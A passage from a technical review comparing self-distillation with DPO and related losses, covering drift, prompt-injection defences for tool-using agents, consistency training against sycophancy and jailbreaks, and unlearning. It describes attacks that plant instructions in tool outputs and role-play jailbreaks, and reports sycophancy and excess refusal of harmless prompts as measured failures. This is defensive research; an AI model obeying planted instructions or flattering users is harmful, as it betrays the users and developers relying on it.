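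The teacher can also repeat the student's failed attempt when it sees that attempt in its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues had the teacher write new solutions with different information in its prompt. When the prompt contained the error messages and any correct solution the student had found, the teacher's new program produced the same output as the failed attempt in 10 per cent of cases. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt raised this to 30 per cent. Students trained with the attempt in the teacher's prompt were less accurate (44.5 against 48.3 per cent) and gave less varied answers (average entropy of 0.23 against 0.38).

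Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can make mathematical reasoning both shorter and less accurate, even when the teacher has a full solution in its prompt. They attribute this to the loss of expressions of uncertainty. A teacher that is given the solution is less likely to write that it is unsure or to try another approach. The student learns the same confident style but has to work without the solution. The richer the information in the teacher's prompt, the less uncertainty it expressed. This helped the student improve quickly on a narrow range of training problems but hurt it on unfamiliar ones, where expressing doubt and changing course are useful. Across four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, performance fell by up to 40 per cent.

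Hübotter and colleagues had seen a similar change in style and considered it an improvement. On average, their SDPO models wrote answers less than a third as long as the GRPO models' answers, with higher accuracy. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Those tests used new questions from the same subjects as the training data, where Kim and colleagues also expect fast improvement. Some expressions of doubt are filler and others lead to a correction, and a teacher that already has the answer does little to help the student tell them apart.

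When the teacher's prompt favours short answers, accuracy falls most on difficult problems. In *CRISP*, Qwen3-8B trained with the stronger conciseness instruction kept its accuracy of 95.7 per cent on MATH-500 but fell from 70.4 to 58.8 per cent on the harder AIME 2025. With the milder instruction, which told the teacher to keep every step that a hard problem needs, it fell only to 65.8 per cent. *CRISP* describes general ability as preserved to within about a point, although Qwen3-8B lost about three points on GPQA under both instructions. The method did not reduce entropy, so self-distillation does not always make a model's answers less varied.

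## What do direct comparisons show?

Self-distillation and preference training usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap between their results can have more than one cause. Four differences matter in most comparisons:

| Difference | Typical self-distillation | Typical DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | The model itself, with or without the extra prompt | Often other models or people |
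| Target | A full distribution at every position | One label for each pair of answers |
| Rejected answer | None | One in every pair |
| Ordinary prompts | Often part of the training, with the base model's predictions as the target | Usually no separate term for them |

Training on ordinary prompts can by itself determine which model drifts less. If only the self-distilled model is trained to keep its old predictions on such prompts, it will probably drift less on them, whether or not soft targets are better in general.

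### Drift after training on the same tasks

Dhouib and colleagues removed some of these differences in an experiment on prompt injection. They trained Gemma-4-12B to ignore instructions planted in tool outputs, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and self-distillation in separate runs. All three runs used the same 5,000 trajectories (records of an agent's tool calls and their results), with the attacks in the same places, and each trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 313 steps. The base model wrote both answers in every DPO pair, so any drift under DPO can't come from imitating another model.

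The 500 questions for measuring drift covered science, general knowledge and arithmetic. The researchers kept only questions that the base model answered correctly and removed any that might provoke a refusal. They also repeated the measurement after a longer schedule with 10,000 trajectories. All figures are in nats per token:

| Training | Forward KL, 5,000 | Reverse KL, 5,000 | Forward KL, 10,000 | Reverse KL, 10,000 |
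|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

By Pinsker's inequality, a token's probability can change by up to 12 percentage points at a position where the KL is 0.030 nats, and by about 2 points where it is 0.0010 nats. The self-distilled model and the base model ranked the same token first at 99.3 per cent of positions. With the longer schedule, the self-distilled model's drift grew proportionally more than that of the other two models, but the DPO model had still drifted more than 20 times as far.

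Part of this advantage follows from the design, because the self-distillation loss on clean trajectories (those without an attack) is the same forward KL that the drift test measures on other prompts. The DPO run scored both answers after attacked prompts, and Dhouib and colleagues describe no clean-prompt anchor for it. The two runs therefore differ in the kind of target, the use of a rejected answer and the presence of an anchor. The study includes neither DPO with a KL penalty on the clean trajectories nor self-distillation on attacked trajectories alone, either of which would help to separate the effects of these differences.

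The design did not fully guarantee this result, because the training consisted entirely of tool-use tasks and the 500 questions involve no tools. Matching the base model on clean tool-use prompts was evidently enough to keep the trained model's predictions almost unchanged on quite different prompts. The experiment also shows that having the base model write the preference pairs does not prevent drift. Dhouib and colleagues suggest likelihood displacement as one mechanism, though they did not track the chosen answers' probabilities.

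### Effects on the agent's work

A small KL is useful to a developer only if the model also keeps its abilities, and Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that their drift measurements don't show that it does. They tested the agents directly on two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. AgentDyn has longer tasks, in which other people's messages may contain legitimate instructions that the agent needs to follow. Both measure how many tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack and how often an attacker achieves a goal.

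The researchers trained Gemma-4-12B on two sources of data. Glaive is a synthetic collection of tool-use conversations, into which they inserted instructions taken from unrelated examples. In the self-generated data, the base model invented its own tasks, solved them and wrote the attacks. Within each source, the losses used the same trajectories, attack positions and inputs. The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds:

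| Data | Loss | AgentDojo tasks completed (%) | AgentDojo attacks succeeding (%) | AgentDyn tasks completed (%) | AgentDyn attacks succeeding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 ± 3.6 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 17.5 ± 3.5 | 1.5 ± 1.2 |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 48.6 ± 0.3 | 2.3 ± 1.5 |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 ± 0.6 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 0.8 | 2.1 ± 1.3 |
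| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 55.6 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.4 |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 60.0 ± 2.4 | 1.6 ± 1.8 |

All the trained models blocked nearly every attack, so they differed mainly in how much ordinary work they could still do. With the Glaive data, self-distillation's completion rate on AgentDyn tasks was 6.9 points higher than DPO's, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. With the self-generated data, the gap was 4.4 points, which is less than two standard errors. On AgentDojo, the two methods scored within 1.3 points of each other with either dataset.

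Changing the data helped DPO as much as changing the loss did. On AgentDyn, DPO gained 7.0 points from the self-generated tasks, which brought it level with self-distillation trained on Glaive. Dhouib and colleagues traced most of the benefit of these tasks to their content. They had steered the model to write tasks in which a tool output legitimately determines the next step, such as a password change that requires a code sent by email. Training might otherwise damage the model's ability to handle such cases. Without this steering, a model self-distilled on its own tasks completed 80.8 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and 56.7 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, only about a point more than with Glaive.

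The steering addresses a failure in which a model makes all the rejected answers less likely by refusing to act on anything a tool returns, including harmless guidance. Dhouib and colleagues collected seven harmless tasks on Gemma that required the agent to act on such guidance. With SecAlign++, the DPO-based defence, the agent left four unfinished, while the base model and the self-distilled model completed all seven. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the counts do not show how common it is. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning left all seven unfinished, although its training used no rejected answers, so rejected answers can't be the whole explanation.

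### Two complete defences

The same study also compares the original SecAlign++ with the complete self-distillation method. On Gemma, SecAlign++ completed 45.6 per cent of AgentDyn tasks and self-distillation completed 60.0 per cent. But SecAlign++ was trained on Alpaca, a set of single instructions without tool use, and used a different input format. When DPO was trained on the self-generated trajectories, with the same inputs as self-distillation, it reached 55.6 per cent, so about two thirds of the original gap came from something other than the loss.

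The gap in completed tasks was also much smaller in other models. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, both methods completed 50.2 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. On Qwen3.8-27B, SecAlign++ completed more tasks than self-distillation on both benchmarks, but by less than 2 points. Self-distillation allowed fewer successful attacks on both models. On Gemma, self-distillation scored 61.5 per cent on WorkBench, a test of workplace tasks without attacks, compared with 66.0 per cent for SecAlign++ and 55.9 per cent for the untrained model.

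Longer training made the comparison less favourable to SecAlign++. Dhouib and colleagues doubled its training on Nemotron to 625 steps, the same number that self-distillation used:

| Nemotron test | No training | SecAlign++, 313 steps | SecAlign++, 625 steps | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python problems (%) | 67.8 | 64.6 | 13.4 | 66.2 |
| HumanEval, Python functions (%) | 87.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
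| Minerva Math (%) | 76.5 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 49.5 | 48.3 | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| AgentDojo attacks succeeding (%) | 11.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The most severe damage in the study was on MBPP, where the score fell from 64.6 to 13.4 per cent. HumanEval also has the model write short Python programs and runs them against tests, but the score there did not fall. A model that had lost the ability to program would probably fail both, so the MBPP drop may come from a change in how the model presents its code. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge also fell, which suggests broader harm. A developer who looked only at the attack rate would have chosen the damaged checkpoint, because it resisted attacks better. This run used the Alpaca pairs, so the damage can be attributed only to SecAlign++ as a whole and does not show what DPO would have done with the shared trajectories.

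A model can resist attacks well without closely matching the base model's distributions. On pairs of clean and attacked AgentDojo prompts, the untrained Gemma model started the attacker's tool call in 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent for SecAlign++ and 12.5 per cent for self-distillation. Although the two defended models had similar rates, SecAlign++'s predictions under attack were 0.062 nats from the base model's clean predictions, compared with 0.011 for self-distillation. All these tests used fixed attacks. Attempts to train an attacker against each defended model mostly failed, so they provide no evidence that either defence would resist a trained attacker.

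### What a rejected answer adds

The prompt-injection experiments changed both the target and the use of a rejected answer at the same time. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods with hard targets. One was an earlier method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in which the model answers a clean prompt and is then trained, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading addition.

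Their DPO runs used that same answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer to the altered prompt as the rejected one. The model being trained wrote every answer, and both methods trained only on altered prompts, so the main differences were the rejected answer and the DPO loss. The researchers tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run with the best balance of safety and usefulness on separate validation data.

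One set of experiments concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In the altered prompts, the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions from MMLU:

| Model | No training (%) | DPO (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 |
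| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 |

DPO did much better than BCT on the smallest model and worse on the other four. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic than before training. The choice of test questions adds only about one point of uncertainty either way, but each figure comes from a single selected run. Accuracy on the unaltered MMLU questions stayed within 2 points of where it started under both methods, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed Gemini's increased sycophancy.

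Irpan and colleagues don't explain this result. Gemini may have already resisted most of the suggestions, so many of its preference pairs may have contained two answers with the same conclusion. DPO would still have pushed one of them down, while BCT would have reinforced the correct answer. Counting the pairs in which both answers reached the same conclusion would test this explanation.

The results on jailbreaks were more favourable to DPO. A jailbreak is a prompt that persuades a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play an amoral character. Here the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly and answered when jailbroken, so the chosen and rejected answers differed in the way that mattered. They measured attack success on ClearHarm, a set of dangerous requests, and willingness to help on harmless WildJailbreak prompts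 written to look like attacks:

| Model | ClearHarm attacks succeeding: no training (%) | DPO (%) | BCT (%) | Harmless prompts answered: no training (%) | DPO (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 20.8 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 76.2 | 89.4 |
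| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 63.8 | 73.1 |

DPO reduced successful attacks on ClearHarm at least as much as BCT did, except on two models, where BCT did better by less than a point. On one set of 105 harmless prompts, every model answered fewer after DPO than after BCT, but the set is so small that most of these differences are within the margin of error. On XSTest, another set of 86 harmless prompts, Gemini answered more after DPO than after BCT (83.7 against 77.9 per cent). Averaged over both sets, its scores under the two methods differ by less than 2 points. DPO's disadvantage on harmless prompts is clearest for Gemma 3 27B, which answered an average of 81 per cent of them after DPO and 91 per cent after BCT.

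Irpan and colleagues left harmless requests out of both training sets to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce unnecessary refusals. The rule for choosing a run also favoured strong defences, but some BCT settings for Gemini gave milder protection and preserved more helpfulness. The labels came from another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose judgements matched the researchers' on 91 per cent of difficult cases about harmful answers and 79 per cent of those about refusals.

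### Matching hidden vectors

One method in the study, activation consistency training (ACT), has a target closer to self-distillation. It trains the model so that its hidden vectors on an altered prompt match those the initial model produces on the clean prompt. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of vectors, averaged over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Like a forward KL, the loss is zero when the match is exact. But it applies only to the prompt, so the model never trains on an answer.

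ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT. On jailbreaks it had less effect and usually fewer side effects. After ACT, Gemini complied with an average of 38 per cent of attacks and answered 88 per cent of the harmless prompts; after BCT, the figures were 6 and 76 per cent. Gemma 3 27B answered all the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after ACT, but 56 per cent of ClearHarm attacks still succeeded. It is hard to say how much of the difference between the methods comes from the kind of target and how much from weaker training, since ACT's loss had a weight of only 0.0001. The weight was that low because even small gradients on the hidden vectors could change the model's behaviour greatly.

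ACT also affects the model differently from BCT, which matches output tokens. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the hidden vectors, while ACT hardly improved the prediction of the target answers.

### Answers written by another model

In the same study, Irpan and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning on an older model's answers with BCT, which applies the same loss to the model's own answers. Both use hard targets, and only the source of the answers differs. In the sycophancy experiments, training on answers from the older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent and Gemma 2 2B's from 61.0 to 52.8 per cent. The three other models changed by less than 2 points. With BCT, no model lost more than 1.2 points.

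For jailbreaks, the answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, which was much closer in ability. Training on them left MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than BCT did. The effect on harmless requests differed between models. Gemini answered 87.5 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 73.1 per cent after training on its own. Gemma 3 27B answered 69.9 per cent after training on the older model's answers, and 89.4 per cent after training on its own. Using the model's own answers protected general ability more reliably than it prevented excessive refusals.

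Training on even a stronger model's general chat answers can lower a student's scores on problems that need long reasoning, even if short multiple-choice tests show little change. Brief further training on the student's own earlier answers often recovers most of the loss, which suggests that the student has copied a style of reasoning it uses badly but kept most of the underlying ability. Answers the student wrote under an unusual prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, tend to cause much less damage, though they are also off-policy. For preserving ability, whether another model wrote the text therefore matters more than whether the text is off-policy.

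Preference pairs may reduce the harm from another model's style, because that style appears in both answers and largely cancels in the margin. But the intended behavior may be hard to learn this way. In an informal trial, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did not learn to talk like a pirate from pairs that preferred pirate answers to normal ones. Lowering β produced some pirate speech, but the model also filled some answers with long strings of asterisks and brackets. This is only an anecdote about one model, but it fits the earlier calculation that a small β keeps the push strong at much larger margins.

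### Forgetting memorised text

Unlearning experiments can compare the two kinds of loss on exactly the same text. Unlearning aims to make a trained model forget particular passages, such as personal details or copyrighted articles, without harming its other abilities. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the fine-tuning objective to lower the log-probability of those passages. It has no stopping point and soon ruins the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss of the same name (NPO) to address this collapse. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) describes NPO as DPO with the unwanted text as the rejected answer and no chosen answer.

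Let r be the change in a passage's log-probability since the start of training. The NPO loss is

L = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr)

NPO's gradient on the passage is 2σ(βr) times that of gradient ascent, where r is the change in the passage's log-probability since the start of training. With β at 0.1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.54 after the log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, and 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. The loss still keeps falling as r goes to minus infinity, so NPO has no finite target either.

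*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with a soft target. The teacher is the original model with the same prompt, but its output is edited. At each position in the unwanted text, UNDIAL subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, applies softmax and trains the student to match the result. Suppose the model has memorised an address in which the next token is "Elm", and gives "Elm" a probability of 0.90, "Oak" 0.06 and all other tokens a combined 0.04. With γ at 3, the target is 0.31 for "Elm", 0.41 for "Oak" and 0.28 for the rest. The tokens other than "Elm" keep their relative probabilities, and the gradient falls to zero once the student matches the target.

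Dong and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, using passages it was known to have memorised. Extraction likelihood measures how many three-token sequences from a passage the model reproduces when given the start of the passage. MAUVE measures how closely the model's writing on other subjects resembles human text, with 1 as the best score. The final column gives the average accuracy on six language-understanding tests.

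| Method and strength | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.20 | 0.72 | 50.3 |
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 0.09 | 0.12 | 48.9 |
| NPO, mild | 0.11 | 0.69 | 51.5 |
| NPO, strong | 0.04 | 0.03 | 42.1 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 49.9 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 49.8 |

When the aim was to halve extraction, NPO and UNDIAL did almost equally well. UNDIAL's soft target helped when the aim was to make the model forget more. Stronger NPO reduced the quality of the model's writing almost to zero, while UNDIAL with γ at 10 removed more of the memorised text and kept a MAUVE score of 0.45. That is still a large drop from 0.72, which the test accuracy does not show. Raising γ from 10 to 30 made little further difference, which is consistent with the address example, where γ = 10 already reduces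 the target for "Elm" to 0.0004.

Dong and colleagues followed the methods over the course of training LLaMA-2 7B on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget some BBC articles and retain others. Under NPO, the model hardly forgot anything at first, then forgot for a short period before collapsing. UNDIAL approached a stable distribution at both learning rates and all four values of γ that they tried, although larger values did more damage to knowledge that the model should have kept. NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, but evidently not soon enough to prevent the collapse. One possible reason is that Adam partly cancels the shrinking.

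In further MUSE tests, UNDIAL was also more stable than NPO and gradient ascent when the model had to forget more articles or handle several requests to forget in sequence. The NPO and gradient ascent scores came from the benchmark's own paper, while Dong and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter for UNDIAL, so the training settings may explain some of the gap. The basic versions of these methods do not train on text to be retained, so UNDIAL's stability did not depend on an anchor of the kind Dhouib and colleagues used.

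Irpan and colleagues had a similar experience with NPO. They tried it as a defence against jailbreaks, could not get good results despite much tuning, and left it out of their main comparison. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) views NPO's training dynamics more favourably. It reports positive scores across checkpoints on a probing test and interprets them as evidence that NPO shapes a stable target, even though the method specifies only what to avoid.

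These results are weaker evidence about ordinary DPO, because its chosen answer partly offsets the push on the rejected one. The ranking of unlearning methods also depends on how researchers combine forgetting, privacy and general ability into one score. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight methods, including NPO and UNDIAL, on ten measures and found that their order could change greatly with the ranking method.

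## Can the two be combined, and which target suits which task?

The objective behind DPO rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. The derivation still holds if the divergence is measured from another model. If that model is a teacher with a better prompt, the result is the teacher's distribution reweighted by the preferences.

### A teacher's distribution reweighted by reward

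Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, built a method of this kind, PBSD, because they consider KL matching alone a poor goal for self-distillation. They argue that the teacher is only the same network with extra context, so its distribution shouldn't be the final target. They also point to the loss of expressed doubt that Kim, Luo and colleagues found. PBSD keeps the objective J from the theory behind DPO but measures the KL from t, where t(y) is the probability that the teacher gives a whole answer. The optimum is then the teacher's distribution reweighted by reward:

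π*(y) = t(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The earlier teacher solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.10, solves it with a diagram with probability 0.70 and fails with probability 0.20. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the target probabilities become 0.12, 0.85 and 0.03. The success rate rises from 80 to 97 per cent, but the diagram is still seven times as likely as algebra because both methods earn the same reward.

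To train towards this target, PBSD samples two answers to each problem at every step. The student writes one from the plain prompt, and the teacher writes the other with a worked solution in its prompt. The teacher's answer always counts as chosen and the student's as rejected. The loss is −log σ(βm_t), where m_t is the usual margin measured against the teacher:

m_t = log( π(chosen)/t(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected)/t(rejected) )

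Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −38 nats under the student and −30 under the teacher, and the rejected answer has −35 under the student and −41 under the teacher. Then m_t is −8 − 6 = −14. With β at 0.1, the loss is 1.62 and the gradient's scale factor is 0.080. Ordinary DPO would start with a loss of 0.69 and a scale factor of 0.050. The teacher's probabilities change only the scale factor, and the update has the same direction as in DPO, so PBSD does not use the teacher's full distribution at each position.

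### What the automatic label rewards

No one grades the answers in PBSD, so the reward has to come from the rule that the teacher always wins. Its form follows from a short calculation. Suppose one answer comes from the teacher and one from a student with distribution s, and an observer has to guess which is which. The odds that answer y is the teacher's and u the student's are t(y)s(u) to t(u)s(y). This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with the reward log(t/s). For a fixed student s, the loss is therefore lowest at a distribution proportional to

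t · (t/s)^(1/β)

In the email example, the student gives "Hi" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.40. With β at 0.1, the formula gives it 0.98, far above the teacher's value. But PBSD draws new pairs at every step. Once the student writes "Hi" more often than the teacher does, the word appears more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones, and the reward changes sign. The student matches the optimum only when its distribution equals the teacher's. Yu and colleagues prove that the reweighted target scores at least as well as the teacher under J, but the proof takes the reward as given. The reward implied by the automatic label disappears as the student approaches the teacher, so in the long run PBSD has the same target as ordinary self-distillation.

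The rejected answers may also contribute less to training than they seem to. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. If every pair had the same scale factor, pushing down the student's answers would therefore cancel out on average, and PBSD would amount to supervised fine-tuning on fresh answers from the teacher. The factors probably are nearly equal for long answers. Yu and colleagues measured a KL of 0.188 nats per token between an 8-billion-parameter student and its teacher, or more than 190 nats over the 1,024 tokens that PBSD allows in training. If the program sums log-probabilities as the formula does, βm_t starts below −19 for answers of that length and the factor is at its maximum. Their statistical analysis favours moderate margins, because a pair is most informative when βm_t is near zero.

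### Results on mathematics and tool use

The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, LoRA adapters and 500 training steps. The main comparison is with OPSD, an earlier self-distillation method that matches the teacher's distribution at every position. OPSD and PBSD had the same learning rate, batch size and answer length. The mathematics figures average three sets of competition problems, with 12 answers sampled per problem:

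| Model and task | No training (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | OPSD (%) | PBSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 61.5 | 59.4 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| 8B, tool use | 61.3 | 61.7 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| 4B, mathematics | 60.9 | 59.7 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| 4B, tool use | 45.7 | 51.1 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| 1.7B, mathematics | 37.3 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| 1.7B, tool use | 36.9 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 44.7 |

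PBSD had the best average in every row, but its lead over OPSD in mathematics was only 0.5 to 1.1 points. On tool use it led by 6 to 8 points, which is six or seven questions on a 94-question test. Because the experiments include no DPO run, they don't show whether the teacher is a better reference than the base model, or whether fresh pairs would have helped DPO just as much. They also don't show what supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's fresh answers would have achieved, because the fine-tuning used the dataset's reasoning traces.

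The claim of steadier training rests on accuracy curves for AIME 2025. OPSD peaked early and then declined, while PBSD kept improving up to step 500. In longer runs at all three model sizes, PBSD stayed within about a point of its step-500 score until step 1,000. The comparison is somewhat biased towards PBSD, because the researchers report scores at the end of training and give the best earlier checkpoint only for PBSD. Stopping OPSD at its peak might close part of the gap. PBSD was also insensitive to β, with accuracy changing by at most 1.6 points on any test between β = 0.02 and β = 0.5.

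On 11 hard problems, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's answers were 2.4 times as long as the teacher's. After OPSD they were 1.1 times as long, and after PBSD 1.6 times. Yu and colleagues take the longer answers after PBSD as a sign that it preserves exploration, but the difference could equally mean that the student had moved less towards the teacher.

After the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, its scores in science, coding and instruction following stayed within a point of where they were, although its KL from the base model on unrelated data was 0.08 nats per token. That is at least twice what Dhouib and colleagues measured for DPO on a different model and task. PBSD has no anchor on ordinary prompts, so its loss doesn't directly limit this drift.

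PBSD needs about as much compute as OPSD. It must sample a second answer per problem, but it needs only each answer's total log-probability, not the full distribution over the vocabulary. GRPO, by comparison, sampled eight answers per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long.

### Adding a stronger teacher to DPO

Developers of small models often have a larger model whose probabilities they can read. Three methods from 2025 feed that information into preference training.

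Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, charge for distance from two models at once, with a price β₁ for the base model and β₂ for the teacher. The optimum starts from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. With equal prices, an answer that has probability 0.01 under the base and 0.25 under the teacher starts at 0.05 before rescaling. The loss is

L = −log σ( (β₁ + β₂) · m − β₂ · m_T )

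where m is the student's ordinary margin and m_T is the margin that the teacher would have in its place. If both prices are 0.1 and m_T is 20 nats, the student needs a margin 10 nats larger to reach the same loss as it would with m_T at zero. The teacher thus adds a measure of how far apart the two answers are, though with one label per pair the loss still has no minimum at a finite margin.

In these experiments the teacher wrote every chosen answer and the small model wrote every rejected one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, daDPO had an AlpacaEval win rate of 81.5 per cent, compared with 78.9 for DPO. Its gain over DPO was 3.1 points for a Vicuna model with a fifth of its weights removed, but only 0.6 with half removed. The standard errors were between 1 and 2 points, and the researchers tried up to twelve combinations of daDPO's two coefficients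 but only three values of β for DPO. Using the teacher as the only reference, as PBSD does, gave worse AlpacaEval results than DPO when half the weights were missing and when student and teacher came from different model families. The base model seems to matter more as a reference when the teacher is very different from the student, and such a difference is less of a concern in self-distillation.

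The method takes a modest amount of compute. For each prompt, the teacher writes one answer and scores two answers. The answers are fixed, so a developer can store the scores. The teacher and student can have different vocabularies, but the teacher can't be a closed model that returns only text, because the method needs its scores.

Advantage-guided distillation uses far more of the teacher's output. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, take two versions of a large model, one from before DPO training and one from after. The log-ratio between them, A(v), shows how much DPO has raised or lowered each token v at a given position. The student writes answers once before training starts, and training then raises the average of A(v) under the student's distribution p at every position. An ordinary fine-tuning term on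 the chosen answers accompanies this. Leaving out that term, the gradient on the logits is

−γ · p(v) · ( A(v) − average A )

where γ is the weight of the teacher's signal. Suppose DPO moved the large model's "Hello" from 0.50 to 0.25 and its "Hi" from 0.40 to 0.65. For the email student, with γ at 1, the gradient is about (0.25, −0.23, −0.02, 0.00). It favours "Hi" at the exact position where the preference applies, which a pair label can't do.

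Unlike a soft target, this signal has its highest average when the student puts all the probability on the one token with the largest ratio, even if both teachers give that token a low probability. A token whose probability DPO raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ has an A of 4.6, compared with 0.49 for "Hi". The fine-tuning term, the student's own low probability for such tokens, and the storing of ratios only for the teachers' top 50 tokens all limit this effect. Raising γ improved the student's answers up to a value of 3, but a reward model scored them lower beyond that.

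With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, the method gave a 1-billion-parameter student a score of 3.88 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers a stronger model grades, while DPO gave 3.40. A student trained to match the DPO-trained teacher's distributions on both answers of each pair, with a fine-tuning term, scored 3.50. The advantage-guided student won two thirds of direct comparisons with the DPO student. The method requires two large models, one of which needs its own DPO run, as well as a round of sampling and storage for the ratios.

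Kwon, Ko and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different judge in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS, 2025). Advantage-guided distillation beat DPO by much less on the same dataset, scoring 3.73 to DPO's 3.70. On a second dataset, DPO scored higher, 3.77 to 3.57.

Their own method, TVKD, uses a DPO-trained teacher to estimate the value of each partial answer. The value is a smoothed maximum of the teacher's logits at that point:

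V = β · log Σ exp( z(v)/β )

TVKD shifts the DPO loss by the change in the teacher's value V over each answer. The intermediate values cancel, and both answers start from the same prompt, so the shift depends only on the difference between the two final values. The student has to widen its margin further when the teacher's final value is higher for the chosen answer.

Kwon and colleagues defend the design with a theorem from reinforcement learning that such value differences leave the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, the theorem requires every outcome to have the same final value. But then the shift would be zero for every pair, so the guarantee can't explain a benefit. A further test doesn't explain one either. The shift picked out the preferred answer in 25.8 per cent of cases, compared with 19.6 per cent for log-probabilities and 50 per cent expected by chance.

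TVKD's benefit was consistent. It scored 3.97 and 3.98 on the two datasets, against 3.70 and 3.77 for DPO, and was also ahead by 0.01 to 0.11 with three other teacher-student pairs. It needs a DPO-trained teacher, access to that teacher's logits, and one pass of the teacher over existing preference pairs, but no new sampling. The researchers did not test it with a weak teacher.

Kwon and colleagues also found that adding the teacher's log-probabilities directly as a reward lowered the score to 3.43, below plain DPO. The same kind of information helped in daDPO, probably because all of daDPO's chosen answers came from the teacher, so the teacher's probabilities agreed with the labels. In Kwon and colleagues' data, the answers and labels came from elsewhere, and the teacher often gave the rejected answer a higher log-probability.

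### DPO with an anchor on ordinary prompts

The simplest combination needs no second teacher. A developer runs DPO on the pairs and adds a forward KL from the base model on prompts whose answers should stay the same:

L = L_DPO + λ · KL(base, student), averaged over positions in ordinary answers

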